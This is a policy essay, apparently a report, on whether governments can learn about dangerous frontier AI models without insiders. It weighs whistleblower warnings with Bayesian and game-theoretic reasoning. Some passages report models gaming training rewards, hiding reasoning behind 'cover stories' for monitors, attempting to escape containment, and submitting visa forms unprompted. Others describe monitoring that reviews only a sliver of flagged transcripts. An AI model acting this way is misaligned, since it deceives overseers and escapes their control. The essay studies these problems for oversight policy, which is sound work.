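People who think insiders can move governments before a disaster could point to the unusually good conditions for Coxon's warning. He had worked at both leading companies, colleagues backed him, and legislators had several proposals ready. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were in place, but favourable political conditions were missing. This fits the theory but is weak support for it, because its supporters can nearly always find a missing condition after a warning fails. They would find it harder to explain why the executive didn't respond to Coxon by using an available power that it had used three months earlier.

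The view that warnings count only after a disaster fits these events better. Its supporters would have expected concern and hearings but no halt, and a stronger response to the breaches than to the resignation. The Commission's demands and the kill-switch bill both followed the breaches. But the breaches didn't lead to a halt either, which suggests that officials need a much more harmful incident than stolen data before they order one. The June order doesn't fit this view, since the government forced two models offline before any comparable public harm.

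It is too early to judge the view that internal documents lead to government action, but slowly. Coxon released no internal records, so supporters of this view would have expected the post itself to have little effect. The first report on the ignored emails at OpenAI appeared on 29 September, the day the Senate talks stalled. After the 1994 tobacco leak, the Food and Drug Administration took 15 months just to propose a rule. A similar delay after the OpenAI report would last until the end of 2027.

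No government halted an industry on one researcher's word, which was the outcome the sceptics wanted. But the senators stalled because they disagreed about how much power to give the government and whether to override state laws, not because they had weighed Coxon's evidence and found it weak. They would have faced the same disagreements if he had brought proof.

The moderate sceptics' standard would also have justified a stronger government response than Coxon got. The Energy Department programme proposed in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could have examined his remark that models recognise tests, without requiring anyone to accept his view of extinction. The bill was still not law at the end of September.

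## What lab employees know that governments cannot see

Officials would need people like Jacob Coxon less if they could find out for themselves what AI companies are building. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) presents the case that ignoring insiders would be reckless because they see models that the public hasn't. Sceptics can answer that officials should get the facts by testing the models or making the companies report, and should disregard employees' fears. The disagreement is about how much a government would miss without insiders.

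### What happens before a release

Staff are usually the first to know when a test goes badly. In February 2025, several Anthropic employees at a conference learned that a controlled trial had indicated a forthcoming Claude model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They studied the results for hours in a hotel room and still weren't sure the model was safe, according to the news site Hvylya, which cites a *Time* investigation. Anthropic delayed the release by ten days.

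On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the most serious level in its own safety framework. OpenAI released the model four weeks later, on 3 September, according to Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026). Five days after the release, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported, so anyone who judged the technology by what customers could use was underestimating it.

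Incidents during internal use can stay hidden for longer. An Anthropic model under test submitted a US visa application in May 2026 and 19 more in August, through a public form on the State Department's website. The department had the forms but apparently didn't know that a model had sent them until Anthropic told it on 8 October, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Anthropic itself may not have noticed much earlier.

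People inside AI companies also argue about whether a model is fit to release or a test is safe to run. Two OpenAI employees, for example, emailed warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, and examining a finished model would not have revealed that argument.

But employees are losing sight of some of this too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), describes how companies are delegating AI research to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. About 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of those. At that rate, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take almost two years to review, though the company could presumably speed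 up in an emergency. An engineer may therefore have seen nothing alarming only because they didn't read the relevant transcript.

### The doubts Axios reported

On 24 November 2026 Axios published the broadest account so far of what lab employees think of their companies' unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees at the two companies no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

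The sources gave two technical reasons. First, companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at winning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety guardrails. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

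An inspector could check much of this. If a model has written cover stories or tried to escape containment in tests, the company should have transcripts in which its stated reasoning doesn't match its actions, or logs of the escape attempts. It is already public that companies have stronger models they haven't released.

The claim in the headline is harder to check. "Many employees" could mean 5% of the research staff or 60%, and people who talk to a reporter about safety are probably more worried than their colleagues. An anonymous survey could measure how many employees are worried, but not whether they are right to be. Several employees also fear that executives will put profits before safety, a prediction that no one can confirm from logs in advance.

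Neither company disputed that staff have these doubts. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. That delay is one of the more useful facts in the article because an outsider could ask Anthropic for its dates.

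Much of the general picture was already public. Pistillo and colleagues quote AI company leaders admitting that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". Mills mainly added evidence that these doubts had spread and that some people wanted to stop training. She also reported a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If companies do this, any official check that depends on a release will miss the most important models.

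### What government testers can measure

Britain's AI Security Institute can measure a dangerous ability itself, without relying on anyone else's claims. In April 2026 a model completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into it without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 completed runs.

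The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result overstates what a customer could do to a well-run company. It is still much better evidence of a dangerous ability than any resignation statement so far, because officials chose the test, ran it and could compare one model with the next.

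The testers compare less well on timing. OpenAI's staff reached their own worrying conclusion about Astra's hacking ability on 6 August, 117 days before the institute published and four weeks before customers got the model. The institute may have had its results much earlier and told ministers privately, so the government's real delay in finding out could be far shorter.

Access is a more serious weakness, because British law doesn't oblige companies to hand over their models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, the second time in a month that it had declined to submit one, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly,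 2026). By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). For those few weeks, British testers' access depended on the US government as well as on the companies.

US officials probably see more than they publish. A senior official told Politico that it had been policy for the US to review "every new frontier model that comes out" before it reaches foreign partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models. It is unlikely to have done that without learning something about the models.

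In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework was still unpublished when the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested records on it. The government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how early in a model's life the tests take place, or whether they cover anything except hacking.

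### What outside evaluators may publish

Companies also invite private evaluators to test their models. The security firm Irregular had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results specific enough for another laboratory to dispute. It reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top category.

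However, an evaluator can publish only what its agreement with the company permits. The public version of what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment to date left out most of the decisive evidence. The evaluators had also planned to verify how much computing power the company devoted to safety, but that check was dropped midway through the project.

More outside evaluators will probably gain access to AI companies' internal work. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised evaluators access like an employee's. An evaluator with that access could see training results and internal incidents as they happen. If the company ignored her findings, she would have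 to decide, as an employee would, whether to report them outside the company.

### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state both incident reports and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries include models that never go on sale, which few other rules cover. But the company does the assessment and writes the summary, so officials learn what managers concluded and may never hear that half the safety team disagreed.

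The federal government added a duty for companies on 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the new Super Intelligence Force would require companies to disclose and fix security incidents. According to Aydogan, the announcement specified no penalties. The new duty followed a company's report rather than an insider's, which gives some support to the view that official channels can work.

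Under both the state and federal rules, the company has to notice an incident and classify it correctly. According to OpenAI's account of one incident, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, a monitoring system flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person started to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Employees could have known about the incident the same afternoon, but no regulator would have unless the company called.

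Several proposals would give officials more information about what happens inside AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in AI agents' work and reporting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens to test whether screeners spot them. A regulator that regularly received such figures would know more about a company's oversight than most of the company's engineers do now.

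### Encryption flaws the companies reported themselves

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before the public (Anthropic, 2026). Officials therefore learned what unreleased models could do without anyone having to resign or leak anything. Agencies had time to prepare a warning, which they published on 2 December.

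This example strongly supports the view that governments can manage without insiders, but it has limits. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but are withholding the exact discovery dates, so the public can't tell whether they waited two days or two months. The official warnings were also hard to interpret. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but it and two other agencies said in a joint statement that day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

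The companies also had little reason to keep quiet. The weaknesses are in mathematics that other people devised, the companies now have to replace the cryptography in their own systems, and publicizing the discovery advertises how capable their models are. None of these reasons would apply to a report that managers had ignored a warning. Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications shows that companies sometimes report embarrassing things, but outsiders can count only the reports that companies chose to make.

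### A dangerous ability found midway through training

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model for 90 days and plans to release it on day 150. On day 45, an engineer tests a saved copy of the unfinished model and finds that it can break into a well-defended network without help. Her team repeats the test, and on day 52 managers agree that the result is real.

Under voluntary reporting, the managers can either call the government the following day, much as OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra the morning after reaching it, or wait for the government's usual tests before release. Those tests happen around day 120, when the run is already over.

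A legal duty removes that choice only if it covers the right event. The model has harmed nobody, so a rule about incidents may not apply. If the law instead requires a report within 15 days of confirming a dangerous ability, the government hears by day 67. But managers who want more time can keep asking for more tests, and if they don't accept the result until day 80, the report can arrive as late as day 95.

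The engineer doesn't have to wait for anyone to agree with her. If she gives her managers two weeks to act and then goes to an agency, officials find out on day 59.

| Route | Day officials learn | Days of training left |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, company calls at once | 53 | 37 |
| Voluntary, company waits for tests before release | 120 | 0 |
| Mandatory, incidents only | Possibly never | 0 |
| Mandatory, ability confirmed on day 52 | 67 | 23 |
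| Mandatory, confirmation delayed to day 80 | 95 | 0 |
| Engineer reports after two weeks | 59 | 31 |

If the company is honest and quick, it reports six days before the engineer does, and her report adds little except a second source. Her report matters most when the company is slow. She can also make the legal duty to report easier to enforce, because she knows that her team confirmed the result on day 52 and that the later tests were an excuse. Without someone like her, a regulator would have trouble proving that the company reported late.

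### Comparing insiders' reports with officials' files

These examples suggest that the gap between what employees and governments know is smallest for what a released model can do, which government testers can measure well. The gap is wider for models still in training and widest for how managers respond to bad news. But there are only a handful of examples, and most come from companies' own announcements.

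A systematic comparison would be more conclusive. An auditor with access to confidential files could extract the specific factual claims from every insider's report of the past few years and check which ones regulators in each jurisdiction already knew about on the day the insider spoke. For the rest, the auditor would record whether the information later arrived through official channels and how long it took. Coxon's remark that models recognise tests would be weak evidence that insiders know things governments don't, since researchers had already published similar findings. William Saunders's 2024 testimony about OpenAI's access controls would be stronger evidence if no agency already knew of the weakness.

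The auditor would also have to ask officials which claims would have changed a decision, because a count alone would be misleading. Suppose the auditor finds 40 claims, and officials already had 30 of them, received six more within a month and never received the other four. Insiders would look nearly redundant, but one of those four claims might have been the only grounds for suspending a training run.

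The auditor's sample would need to include warnings that stayed inside companies, such as the two OpenAI employees' emails. A sample of only the reports that reached a regulator would leave out the cases in which officials knew least. Companies would have to open their internal complaint files, and no federal agency can currently make them do so routinely.

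## Documents compared with expressed concern

Officials who learn something new from an insider still have to decide how far to believe it. People who take tobacco as their model think internal records should carry much more weight with officials than anyone's alarm. Those who put more faith in early warnings reply that a future danger may leave few records, so an official who insists on records could wait too long.

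### How far one disclosure should move an official

Bayes' rule, from probability theory, gives the size of the change. It works with odds, so a 5% chance becomes 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The official takes the odds before the disclosure (the prior odds) and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it (the posterior odds):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a model in training is dangerous enough to justify a halt. A researcher then resigns in alarm, and the official judges such a resignation 2.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't. This raises the probability of danger to about 12% (odds of 2.5 to 19). If someone instead leaks an internal test report in which the model disabled its monitoring software, and the official judges that evidence 30 times as likely if the model is dangerous,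 the probability rises to about 61% (odds of 30 to 19).

These ratios are invented, and the result also depends on what the official believed beforehand.

| Probability before | After the resignation (ratio 2.5) | After the test report (ratio 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 23% |
| 5% | 12% | 61% |
| 20% | 38% | 88% |

The test report has a higher likelihood ratio than the resignation mainly because a safe model would seldom switch off its monitor. People resign from safe companies for many reasons, including fears they had when they joined.

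In the earlier invented example, a six-month halt was worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeded 10%. By that standard, a single resignation with a ratio of 2.5 would be enough to stop a training run, but 2.5 is too high for a resignation that the official only read about in the news.

### Counting the people who stay silent

Suppose AI companies have 3,000 employees who could speak out, and each does so in a given year with probability 0.1% if all is well and 0.3% if there is a danger. The official should then expect three warnings in a safe year and nine in a dangerous one. The chance of at least one warning is about 95% in a safe year and almost 100% in a dangerous one. News that somebody has resigned in alarm is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely if there is a danger, and it raises the official's estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to 5.2%.

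An official who had picked one engineer in advance and then saw her resign could use a likelihood ratio of 3. But newspapers report on whoever speaks out, and among 3,000 people someone nearly always does, so a news report of a warning is weaker evidence.

Nine independent warnings each multiply the odds of danger by three, for a combined factor of 19,683. Each of the other 2,991 employees' silence is slight evidence of safety, and in total their silence divides the odds by about 400. Together, the warnings and the silence favour danger by about 49 to 1, which raises the official's estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to 72%. By the same calculation, exactly three warnings favour safety by about 15 to 1, since three is the number to expect in a safe year.

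This reasoning works only if the silent employees were free to speak. If contracts or fear would have kept 2,000 of them quiet whatever they saw, only the silence of the other 1,000 is evidence, and the same three warnings favour danger by nearly 4 to 1. An official interpreting a handful of resignations should find out whether the company's exit agreements restrict what people can say.

### Warnings that depend on each other

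The figure of 49 to 1 also assumes that all nine people decided independently to speak out. If only three did, and each always persuades two friends to follow whether or not there is a danger, the ratio falls to under 4 to 1. The official's estimate then rises from 5% to 16%.

Shared opinions have a similar effect even if people don't copy each other. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an alarming essay or film triples everyone's willingness to speak, again regardless of the danger. Nine warnings could then easily come from a safe year with such an essay or film, so they favour danger by only about 8 to 1.

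The departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI in May 2024 "galvanised" other former employees to speak out, according to NZ Herald, and some of those who did had ties to effective altruism. But *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left within months, said the departures weren't coordinated. People can influence each other without coordinating, so the two accounts may both be right.

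A larger crowd doesn't solve the problem. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of *n* correlated voters is worth, where γ is the correlation between any two of them:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

A group with correlation γ among its members never counts as more than 1/γ independent people, however large it is. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,100 employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development would count as about ten. Nobody has measured the correlation among the signatories, and because people who disagree with a letter don't sign it, a letter isn't quite a vote.

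Who agrees with a warning therefore matters more than how many people agree. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises a 1992 result by Ladha, who found that a majority can be more accurate when separate groups tend to err in opposite directions, even if some voters are poorly informed. An official should give more weight to a warning signed by a worried safety researcher and a colleague who has always found such worries overblown than to one signed by ten worried safety researchers.

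Officials can also count the same insider twice without noticing. Nolan (2025) describes "The OpenAI Files", which two nonprofit watchdogs compiled from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts. Anyone who had followed the press coverage would already have read accounts from some of the same insiders.

### What a sacrifice proves

Insiders can make their warnings more credible by giving something up. Economists call this a costly signal, a sacrifice most people would make only if they meant what they said.

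Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. He valued them at roughly $1.7 million, while TIME puts the figure at about $2 million. In a discussion that simeon_c started on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo estimated that they made up about 85% of his family's net worth. According to Sizzltek's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, he kept the shares after OpenAI gave up its threat to take them. That doesn't weaken the signal, because when he refused to sign, he expected to lose them.

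In the same discussion he wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He also remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. His sacrifice was strong evidence that he cared about speaking freely, but he didn't yet have a specific claim that it could support.

A sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Suppose 60% of a company's staff would believe in a danger if it were real, and 30% would believe in it even if it were not. If employees lose little by speaking out, 2% of the believers might do it, along with 1% of the others, who want attention or have a grudge. A given employee is then about 1.2 times as likely to warn if the danger is real as if it is not. If speaking out means giving up a fortune, only believers do it, and the ratio rises to 2. A larger sacrifice can't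 raise it further, because it can only prove that the employee believes in the danger, and that belief is only twice as likely when the danger is real.

Paying a price is common among whistleblowers in any case. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87% had apparently acted partly for moral reasons. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of them, and speaking out harmed the careers of 43–57%. (The ranges reflect cases with missing information.)

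Those figures support the idea that whistleblowers are usually sincere. But Beri and Baker note that they included only people whose tips succeeded, so the sample can't show how often sincere whistleblowers are mistaken, which is needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

### Models of how people respond to an official's rule

Insiders and companies react to how officials use reports, so the ratios treated as fixed so far can change in practice. Several formal models describe the consequences.

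Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a game with three players: an official who wants to stop misconduct, a monitor who sees what a possible wrongdoer does but can't prove it, and the possible wrongdoer, who can retaliate against the monitor. Their main result is that the official's interventions must not match the monitor's reports too closely. If an intervention nearly always follows a complaint, the wrongdoer knows whom to punish and can stop the complaints altogether by threatening to do so.

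In an invented example, insiders have complained about 10% of the firms a regulator oversees. If the regulator inspects 80% of the firms with complaints and 2% of the others, a manager who sees an inspector arrive can be 82% sure that someone complained. If it inspects 40% and 20%, the manager can be only 18% sure. The second policy misses more of the firms that insiders complained about, but insiders have less to fear and will tell the regulator more. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise first getting people to complain and then raising both rates in proportion, for example to 80% and 40%, which leaves the manager no better informed.

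Officials can also learn from how complaints change as they raise the rates. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that such experiments can establish bounds on the true level of misconduct even if no report can be verified and some monitors are malicious. A count of complaints can't do this, because silence may mean that all is well or that everyone is afraid. They cite eBay, where buyers and sellers could retaliate against bad reviews and 99.1% of feedback was positive.

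Only a few companies train frontier models, so officials could inspect all of them regularly and add visits after a complaint. A single visit would then reveal little about who had complained. Halting a training run is harder to disguise, because officials can't stop innocent companies' runs at random to protect an informant.

Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, warn against adding up unproven accusations. If there is an independent 80% chance that someone committed each of two offences, the chance that they committed at least one is 96%. Convicting on that combined probability changes how people behave. When the punishment is severe, conviction comes to require a report from every witness, so an offender can stay safe by committing only one offence. A witness who sees that offence then has reason to think the other witness saw nothing,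 and fears retaliation if nobody backs her up. In their model, adding witnesses makes the reports, taken together, less informative.

An official who concludes that so many worried employees must have seen something would be making this mistake, and a halt would be the severe punishment. Pei and Strulovici recommend judging each accusation separately. They find that when officials can't avoid adding accusations up, a milder penalty can produce more informative reports. This is another reason to inspect specific claims before considering a halt.

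In 2008, Michael Ting, a political scientist at Columbia University, modeled when politicians benefit from protecting whistleblowers. An employee's effort determines how good a project is, and a manager decides whether to approve it. The employee can blow the whistle, which reveals the project's quality to a politician who may overrule the manager. If the manager tends to reject projects, protection is always beneficial. But if the manager tends to approve them, protection may reduce employees' effort so much that the politician would do better to ban whistleblowing.

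AI executives under commercial pressure probably resemble the second manager, so Ting's model may count against whistleblower laws. Whether it does depends on how much harm a bad project would do. A politician who thinks an unsafe AI system could kill many people would accept a lot of lost effort to find out whether a system is unsafe. Ting also assumes that whistleblowing reveals the truth about the project, which a resignation statement seldom does.

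Two other models examine when a report is informative. *Whistleblowing and compliance in the judicial hierarchy* finds that whistleblowing is most informative when it is rare, which is consistent with the calculation for the 3,000 employees. In *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), about Britain's health service, too few reports are genuine to justify investigating every one, so investigators look at how many colleagues support the person who made the report. They accept a report of a severe violation regardless of colleagues' support if outsiders can verify it. A severe danger in an unreleased AI model may not meet that condition, because outsiders can't see it.

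### What documents leave out

Leaked records also have weaknesses, one of which is that the leaker chooses which records to release. Suppose a company runs 200 tests on a safe model and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one alarming report is 87%, so a leaker who searches for one will usually find it. The existence of such a report alone therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.15. To justify a ratio of 30, an official has to know that the report came from an important test or see the other 199 results.

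Documents can also lack context. Leopold Aschenbrenner linked his dismissal from OpenAI to a memo he had written about its security. thezvi stresses that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, and that he had also refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. The full memo would show what he warned about, but not why OpenAI fired him.

The possibility of forgery matters most for the strongest documents. Suppose a genuine damning report leaks in 30% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones, so that a leak is 30 times as likely in a dangerous case. If there is also a 2% chance in either case that someone circulates a convincing fake, the ratio drops to about 10.5, and an official who initially put the probability of danger at 5% ends at 36% instead of 61%. Officials can recover most of the difference by asking the company for the original, if they have the power to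 demand it.

A genuine signature on a document may not show what the signer knew. Some of OpenAI's leaked exit documents carried executives' signatures, according to Gizmodo. Business Insider notes that Sam Altman had signed papers with such language in April 2023, though he later said he "did not know this was happening". The papers prove what the company could do to its former staff, but not that Altman had read the relevant passages. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). The signature makes that charge more plausible, but Markov works for a competitor, and a judge would still want to question both men.

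Sometimes the record that could settle a dispute no longer exists. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company cited a "breach of trust", while the three accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. According to Constantin, OpenAI had checked their personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the outside group Redwood Research, were set to use disappearing messages. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders, which nobody can check if the messages are gone. Nolan (2026) concludes more broadly, in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

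The most serious limit of documents is that they can't prove harm that hasn't happened yet. Unlike the tobacco papers, a memo about an AI model's future behaviour is still a forecast. Test results come closer to proof, but they become less reliable as models learn to behave well under observation. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, the most dangerous model might get the best test results, and an official who accepted only documents would be wrongly reassured.

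### Which AI disclosures outsiders could check

A claim can be checked without a document if it is specific enough. In 2024, for example, Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but the company later admitted it. By contrast, no record could refute Steven Adler's statement, when he left OpenAI, that AI companies were taking a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, 2025).

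| Disclosure | Kind of evidence | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton leaves Google, 2023 | Expressed concern | No |
| Leike leaves OpenAI, 2024 | Expressed concern | Hardly, because he named no incident |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Leaked documents | Yes, and OpenAI changed them |
| Kokotajlo on the tests in India, 2024 | Specific statement | Yes, and Microsoft confirmed it |
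| Right-to-warn letter, 2024 | Mostly expressed concern | Only what it said about confidentiality agreements |
| Saunders on access controls, 2024 | Specific testimony | Yes, with access to OpenAI's systems |
| Adler leaves OpenAI, 2025 | Expressed concern | No |
| Markov on Altman, 2025 | Court declaration | Partly, against company papers and other witnesses |
| Coxon leaves Anthropic, 2026 | Mostly expressed concern | Only his remark that models recognise tests |
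| OpenAI employees' emails on monitoring, 2026 | Internal messages that journalists saw | Yes, for the warning and the reply |
| Mills's sources on unreleased models, 2026 | Anonymous statements | Partly, with access to transcripts and logs |

Only two of these disclosures rest mainly on internal records. One was about contracts and the other about monitoring, and neither included a test result showing that a model was too dangerous to train. Officials have therefore not yet had to respond to the kind of leak assigned a ratio of 30 in the example, and their inaction is weak evidence of how they would respond to one.

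The table also suggests that officials have an option besides waiting for a leak or trusting an insider's judgement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors interview employees and ask them to check the company's declarations or supply facts that should match them. An engineer wouldn't have to copy any files or even suspect a violation. If the company declares that it monitored every test and she remembers two that it didn't, the inspectors know which logs to request. A company could defeat the method by telling each employee very little or by getting loyal staff to lie, but both get harder as more people are involved.

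### Measuring the ratios

Real data could replace the invented ratios. An agency could log each insider's report as it arrives, note whether it came with records, and later add what inspectors found. It would also have to inspect models that nobody had complained about, to learn how often insiders give no warning about a dangerous model.

Suppose the agency eventually examined 240 models and found 40 of them dangerous. If insiders had raised the alarm over 20 of the dangerous models and 40 of the 200 safe ones, alarms would be 2.5 times as common for dangerous models (50%) as for safe ones (20%). If they had leaked damning records on 12 of the dangerous models and two of the safe ones, leaks would be 30 times as common for dangerous models (30%) as for safe ones (1%).

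So few companies train frontier models that collecting 240 cases would take many years. Inspectors could also find out far more easily whether a company had skipped a test than whether its next model would escape control. Agencies that have spent decades receiving tips about fraud or unsafe products could start sooner with their own confidential files, which include the failed tips that Beri and Baker couldn't find. If alarm without records had a ratio close to one even when the insider had sacrificed a lot, the sceptics would be right to discount it. If specific statements were nearly as informative as documents, officials would have little reason to wait for a leak.

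## Confidential reports compared with public disclosure

An insider with a specific claim or damning records has to choose whom to tell. People who see insiders as fire alarms tend to favour publicity, because Congress can't respond to a warning it never hears. Those who care most about documents more often favour a confidential report, because an agency can examine records that newspapers shouldn't print. In the United States, the choice also often determines whether the employer can legally fire the insider.

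### What an insider can tell an agency in private

A confidential report can include evidence that would be dangerous to publish. Suppose a model in training breaks into a test network through a previously unknown flaw. To prove it, an engineer would have to explain the flaw, and publishing the explanation would help attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI had this problem with the cryptographic weaknesses their models found, so they told the US government first and kept their methods from the public. An insider who goes to a newspaper has to leave out similar details, often the ones needed to check the claim, so readers mostly learn that the insider is concerned.

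An agency with legal powers can also get more information from a company than the public can. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). By then OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27.

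The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Investigators in that position know roughly how many incidents there were but little about most of them, so an employee who privately described even five could tell them what to demand next.

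Outsiders can't see whether anyone acts on a confidential report. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may have investigated the OpenAI insiders' 2024 complaint and found nothing, or it may not have investigated it at all.

Officials may also have too many tips to read. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. They cite a complaint that only 30 to 50 employees review the tips, which would mean 500 to 830 tips per employee. The number of awards understates how many tips were useful, because the SEC pays only when a case brings in more than $1 million in penalties. An AI agency would receive far fewer tips, but it might have very few people who could understand them.

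### Pressure on officials who would rather wait

Publicity makes it harder for officials to do nothing. Once the SEC complaint became public, senators wrote to OpenAI twice within three weeks. Ed Pierson wrote letters about Boeing, but the Federal Aviation Administration interviewed him only after he had testified to Congress.

Publicity should help most in cases like Pierson's, where the agency had the power to act but was unwilling to use it. If the agency lacks the power, publicity has to persuade legislators to create it, which takes much longer. For example, Jacob Coxon's resignation made the Senate talks more urgent, but they produced no bill before the election.

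Legislators can also lack the power to compel testimony. In August 2026, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. They also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker could arrange that (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

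Going public also has drawbacks for the insider's cause. The company learns that somebody is talking, so it can restrict access to records and prepare a defence. Politicians tend to respond to the part of the story they understand best, which in 2024 was OpenAI's employment contracts.

Reporting privately first seems safer, because an insider can still go public later but cannot make a public disclosure private again. The difficulty is deciding how long to wait before going public. In the earlier example of a 90-day training run, an engineer went to an agency on day 59. European rules normally give an authority up to three months to tell a whistleblower what it has done. If she waited the full three months before going to the press, her story would appear around day 150, two months after training had ended and about when the company planned to release the model.

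### Dangers that break no law

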